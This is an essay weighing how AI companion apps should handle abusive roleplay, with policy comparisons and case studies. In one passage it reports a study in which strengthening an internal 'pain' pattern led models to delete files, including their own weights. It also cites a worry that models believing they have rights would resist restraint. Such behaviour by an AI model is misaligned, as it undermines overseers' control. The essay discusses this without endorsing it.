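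It is unclear whether the rule covers a user who bullies Mara. A story about a violent marriage is a dark creative theme. Fifty evenings of the same insults with hardly any plot look more like cruelty without a purpose, although the user could argue that his enjoyment is a purpose. Older parts of the policy matter more for many scenes. They ban glorifying or trivialising graphic or sexual violence, and they ban all erotic chat, so a sexual scene with Mara would break the rules even if the user were kind to her.

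The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate torture or other serious violence. That rule concerns real acts, and the rules for fiction are looser. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of an edition from earlier that year, models may produce erotica and gore in appropriate contexts, and the only content banned in every context is sexual content involving minors.

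ChatGPT is stricter about sex than that summary suggests. OpenAI has repeatedly postponed an "adult mode" that would allow erotica, and Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode still had no launch date.

Replika's restriction of sexual roleplay and Character.AI's ban on under-18s, the best-known rule changes at companion apps, also concerned sex and age. In 2025, New York and California passed the first American laws on companion chatbots. These mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when a user mentions suicide. Neither law restricts how an adult may treat an invented adult character.

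### Whether the rule protects the model

Anthropic developed the conversation-ending feature mainly as part of its research on AI welfare. In its constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, Anthropic calls the model's moral status "deeply uncertain". Concern for the model's welfare is a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on the research on aggression. Bullying Mara could be wrong if the model suffered, even if it somehow made men kinder to their wives. A company might also avoid compliant characters for the wives' sake, whether or not models feel anything.

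Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks Anthropic's approach is a serious mistake. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's evidence is circular because the company trains Claude on a text that treats it as a possible moral patient (a being whose interests count morally), which leads Claude to express uncertainty about whether it is one. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 put its own chance of being conscious at 15–20%. If Suleyman is right, that number reflects only how Anthropic trained the model. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* makes a similar point by comparing interviews with models to a pastry chef asking his croissant whether it is flaky.

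Suleyman also thinks that consciousness probably requires a living body. His most urgent worry is control, because he expects a model that believes it has rights to be much harder to restrain. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that when an interviewer asked him whether Microsoft would ever take the same approach, he answered, "No. Not while I'm around."

The circularity argument is persuasive about Claude's own statements, but it doesn't show that models feel nothing, and Anthropic claims only to be uncertain. Some evidence also comes from models that Anthropic didn't train. SmarterArticles describes *The Pain Axis*, a September 2026 paper by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg that examined 25 models with public weights. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. When they strengthened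 the pattern, the models described themselves as worthless and chose much more often to delete files, including their own weights.

A model could have learned such a pattern from human writing about pain without feeling any. It would be useful to know whether the pattern also appears when the model plays a character who gets hurt. If it doesn't, that would be some reason to think of the model as an actor and to exempt dark fiction, as Anthropic does.

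Others object to Suleyman's position on different grounds. One reply in *Mustafa Suleyman's seemingly conscious AI post* argues that his proposals would hide the evidence if models did come to think of themselves as conscious. Robert Long, who founded the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, told 80,000 Hours that people are especially bad at caring about unfamiliar minds when they can profit from not caring. Microsoft therefore has a motive to dismiss the question, but that doesn't make Suleyman wrong. Anthropic is also in an awkward position. The Irish Times' *Anthropic wants us to be kind to our chatbots. This raises questions* (2026) asks whether a company whose models became conscious would be a "benevolent slave owner".

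The worry about control mainly concerns what developers teach models in training. A company could write Mara as a woman who walks out on a bully without teaching the model that it has feelings. But Suleyman's views bear on how she should object, because he wrote in a 2025 essay quoted by Willison that an AI must not arouse people's empathy "by claiming it suffers". If Mara sobs that her husband is destroying her, she does this, and a user who half believes she is real might become more confused. She could instead say "Don't speak to me like that", which sets a limit without describing any suffering.

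Anthropic's narrow rule is easy to defend without knowing whether models feel anything, because ending a few extremely cruel conversations takes little away from users. Concern for models would be a weaker reason to refuse dark fiction in general, because users would lose much more and it isn't clear that playing a victim harms a model.

### What each option costs if it is wrong

If models have no interests that matter, the choice depends on how it affects users and the people around them. Each option makes sense on some reading of the evidence and has drawbacks if that reading is wrong.

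| Option | Who has most reason to favour it | Cost if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Play along freely, even with a submissive character | People who believe in catharsis, substitution or harmless fiction | Some users practise abuse and learn that it works |
| Play along, but give the character limits | People who think the harm comes from seeing abuse succeed | Users with harmless reasons for wanting submission don't get it, and others may enjoy the fight |
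| Check in outside the story | People who think cruel scenes sometimes reveal trouble at home | The model interrupts many users for nothing |
| Refuse | People who think practising the words does the harm | Writers, survivors and players lose their scenes, and some users move to less careful apps |
| Restrict by age | People who think adults can judge the risk for themselves but teenagers can't | Adults lose access, while some teenagers get in anyway |

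Catharsis is a poor reason to let AI models play along freely with abusive roleplay, since angry people who attacked a stand-in for their enemy became slightly angrier. The argument that such roleplay is only fiction is better, because research on violent games makes a large average effect on aggression unlikely. But a company that relied on this argument might not notice if it was wrong, because the app's records wouldn't show whether thousands of men had become a little more contemptuous of their girlfriends.

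Refusing every abusive scene is hard to justify on present evidence. Nobody has shown that typing cruel words reliably makes people crueler, and legitimate users would certainly lose scenes they have good reason to want. Refusal could also put somebody in danger if even a few men abuse a character instead of a person. The evidence for this substitution is weak too, but a company that refuses everyone is assuming it doesn't happen.

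In most cases, having the character set limits on how she is treated does the least harm if it turns out to be the wrong choice. If abusive roleplay is only fiction, the user still gets a story, though the character playing his wife gets angry at him. He also stops seeing bullying succeed, which helps if that is the source of the harm. It is still a guess that this would change how he treats anyone, so a company shouldn't advertise it as a treatment.

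People who enjoy domination as a fantasy would lose the most from limits on abusive roleplay. A company could reduce this loss by letting adults choose a submissive character for a self-contained story, while having companions that remember the user for months set limits by default. This distinction seems sensible because a self-contained story is more like a novel, while a companion that asks about the user's day is more like a girlfriend, but no experiment has compared the two.

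Checking in makes the most sense if selection explains much of the link between cruelty to machines and cruelty to people. The roleplay would then be a symptom, and taking it away would not address the cause. But cruel dialogue alone is a poor sign of danger, so a model should respond mainly to what the user reveals about his life. If he says outside the story that his girlfriend is afraid of him, the model has a much better reason to check in than anything he has called Mara.

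#### Restricting by age

An age limit lets a company offer adults a version that minors can't use, but the company has to be able to tell which users are adults. OpenAI's age-checking technology at one point mistook about 12% of underage users for adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. In an app with a million users, a tenth of them under 18, that error rate would give 12,000 minors the adult version. A stricter check would let in fewer minors but lock out more adults.

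Even when the check works, teenagers don't necessarily get a safe version. In August 2026, OpenAI began trying to enrol all young users in a stricter mode automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). By October, Common Sense Media had found that guardrails in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

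The case for stricter rules for teenagers also rests mostly on caution. Many studies of violent games are about adolescents, and they found small effects at most. But teenagers have less experience of relationships to compare Mara with, and most people accept restrictions on a 15-year-old that they wouldn't accept on an adult. A company should still design the adult version assuming that some teenagers will see it.

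### A novelist's torture scene

If a novelist asks a model for a chapter in which a secret policeman tortures a prisoner until he betrays his brother, the model should write it. She isn't acting out a grievance, and the research on venting and on habits gives no reason to think the chapter will make her more aggressive. The argument for giving characters limits doesn't apply either, because the plot depends on the prisoner being unable to walk away.

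Both companies' rules appear to allow the scene, as long as it doesn't glorify the violence. The rules won't help her if the model refuses anyway. Someone on OpenAI's forum made a similar complaint about refusals to write erotica, in a post titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*.

The novelist may need thirty drafts, so coming back to the scene every day shows only that she is working. She might also improvise, playing the policeman while the model plays the prisoner, which would make her harder to distinguish from someone who just enjoys hurting the prisoner. But if that person isn't angry with anyone real, there is little evidence that the scene makes him dangerous either.

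The model should respond differently if the writer asks for more technical detail than the book could use. It can leave out a reliable method for suffocating someone without leaving marks and still write a frightening chapter in which readers believe that the prisoner can't breathe. How much detail is too much depends on how dangerous the information is, so experiments on aggression can't settle it. If the writer turned out to be 15, a model might reasonably write a less graphic version, but refusing the subject altogether would be excessive, because teenagers write about terrible things too.

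### A survivor who confronts her abuser

A woman who left a violent husband two years ago asks the model to play him so that she can practise telling him what he did. The model has to play a fairly convincing bully, because she would get no practice at standing her ground if he apologised at her first sentence. But if the character wears her down as the real man did, she could end up worse off than before.

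The model should agree, but first it should ask what she wants to be able to say, which subjects to avoid, and what word will stop the scene. If she starts to give in or stops answering, it should stop playing the part and ask how she is. These precautions come from psychodrama and common sense. Practice with a model could plausibly help, but there is little evidence that it does.

The evidence on anger is more useful for deciding what the scene should be like. It suggests she should work out what happened and what she wants to tell him, not just scream at him for an hour. The model could steer her towards this by pausing now and then to ask whether she said what she meant to. If she comes back every night for months and leaves more upset each time, the practice has probably stopped helping and the model should tell her so, though how many evenings it should wait is a matter of judgement.

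Her use of a real man's name isn't a reason to suspect her of anything. It matters more whether she plans to meet him, because a confrontation that is safe in an app could be very dangerous in person. The model should ask whether she expects to see him and, if so, suggest that she first talk to a domestic violence service about her safety. The model should respond differently if she is 15 and the man is her stepfather, because she may still be living with him. She then needs an adult who can protect her, and a rehearsal could encourage her to confront him alone.

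A company that sold these scenes as a treatment for trauma would also have to meet Anthropic's requirement that a qualified person review recommendations about treating a mental health condition before they reach the patient. That review would be difficult in an improvised scene, where the next line comes within seconds. Practising a hard conversation probably doesn't count as treatment, but that depends partly on what the company promises the user.

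### A user who degrades the same companion every night

This man has been bullying Mara every evening for months. No real woman appears in the story, and he has said nothing about hurting anyone.

The best option is for the model to keep playing Mara but stop playing her as compliant. She could object once, leave if the user carries on, and still remember what happened the next evening. If the company has let her submit for months, it should tell him that the character is changing so that he doesn't mistake her new limits for a malfunction.

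If the user arrives angry, the experiments on venting are a further reason to steer him into a different story. If he is calm, the case for giving Mara limits depends on the weaker evidence about habits.

Nobody knows whether a hundred sessions of abusive roleplay do more harm than one. If harm does build up, it will be greatest in users who have kept this up for months, so a company could reasonably give them more attention than users who have played a single scene. That precaution would be based on a theory.

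After some weeks, the model could step out of the story once and ask the user how things are at home. Asking every night would only teach him to click past the question. If he says that he lives alone and likes playing a brute, the model should accept his answer unless he has told it something different. If he says that he talks to his girlfriend the way he talks in the story, the model can talk to him about her, and going straight back to the scene would be irresponsible.

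He might reply that he wants a submissive Mara because he and his former girlfriend enjoyed such games. This is the hardest version of the case, because he may be harmless and the model can't check. A self-contained story would give him most of what he wants, on an app that allows it. The existing evidence isn't strong enough to justify refusing him that too.

If the user turned out to be a 15-year-old boy, the model should end the abusive scenes. The evidence doesn't show that they would harm him more than they would harm an adult, but a company has little reason to offer him a wife character to humiliate while that question is unsettled.

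### A user who names his former partner and describes plans

Another man creates a character with his former girlfriend's name, job and way of talking. At first he only insults the character. Of the four cases, this is the closest to Bushman's punching bag experiment, so he may well come away slightly angrier. He may also meet the real woman, and the insults he has practised would apply directly to her.

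The model should decline to play her as his victim and offer to talk about the break-up instead. The evidence against the scene is modest, but refusing it deprives him of little, since he can still have a story about invented people. The woman also has an interest in how he uses her identity. She hasn't agreed to this, and many people in her position would object even if the scene could never affect them. This is a moral judgement that doesn't depend on the experimental findings.

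The model shouldn't end the conversation just because he names her. He might want to practise an apology, or she might have been the one who abused him. The model can ask what he wants to get from the scene before deciding whether to play along.

If the user then writes that the woman leaves work at six on Thursdays and that he will be waiting by her car, the model has to treat this as a possible threat to a real person. The argument that the roleplay is fiction doesn't cover a real place and time, and neither catharsis nor substitution is a reason to help someone prepare an attack.

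The model should leave the character at once, tell him that this sounds real, and ask whether he intends to hurt her. It must not help him find her, work out her routine or get into her phone. Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent and facilitating violence or intimidation against them, with no exception for roleplay. Ending the chat, the usual response to cruelty, would be a mistake here. According to SmarterArticles, Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when the user may be at imminent risk of harming himself or others. If the model closed the chat, he would still know where she parks, and the model could no longer try to talk him out of going.

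A detail like her schedule can make it much more likely that a user is dangerous, even if most people who mention one are harmless. Suppose 100,000 users name a character after a former partner, and 100 of them seriously intend to attack her. Half of those 100 mention where she will be, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Then 50 dangerous users and 999 others would mention it, so a user who did would have about a 1 in 21 chance of being dangerous, up from 1 in 1,000.

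Those figures are invented, but they illustrate why the right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A 1 in 21 chance that he will attack her easily justifies stopping the scene and asking him about it. It may not justify sending the police to his home, because 20 of every 21 visits would be to somebody who meant no harm. The chance would be considerably higher if he mentioned a weapon, a date, having already followed her, or earlier violence towards her. Of these, a history of violence has the best support in research on offending. How much weight to give the others in a chat, and how high the chance must be before someone calls the police, are matters of judgement.

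Anthropic commits to reporting child sexual abuse to the authorities, but its usage policy makes no such commitment about threats against adults. A company that lets people base characters on real people should decide how it will respond to such threats before it receives one. After the model asks its question, it would be reasonable to have a trained person read the conversation before anyone calls the police, although that person would also read the private stories of many people who meant no harm.
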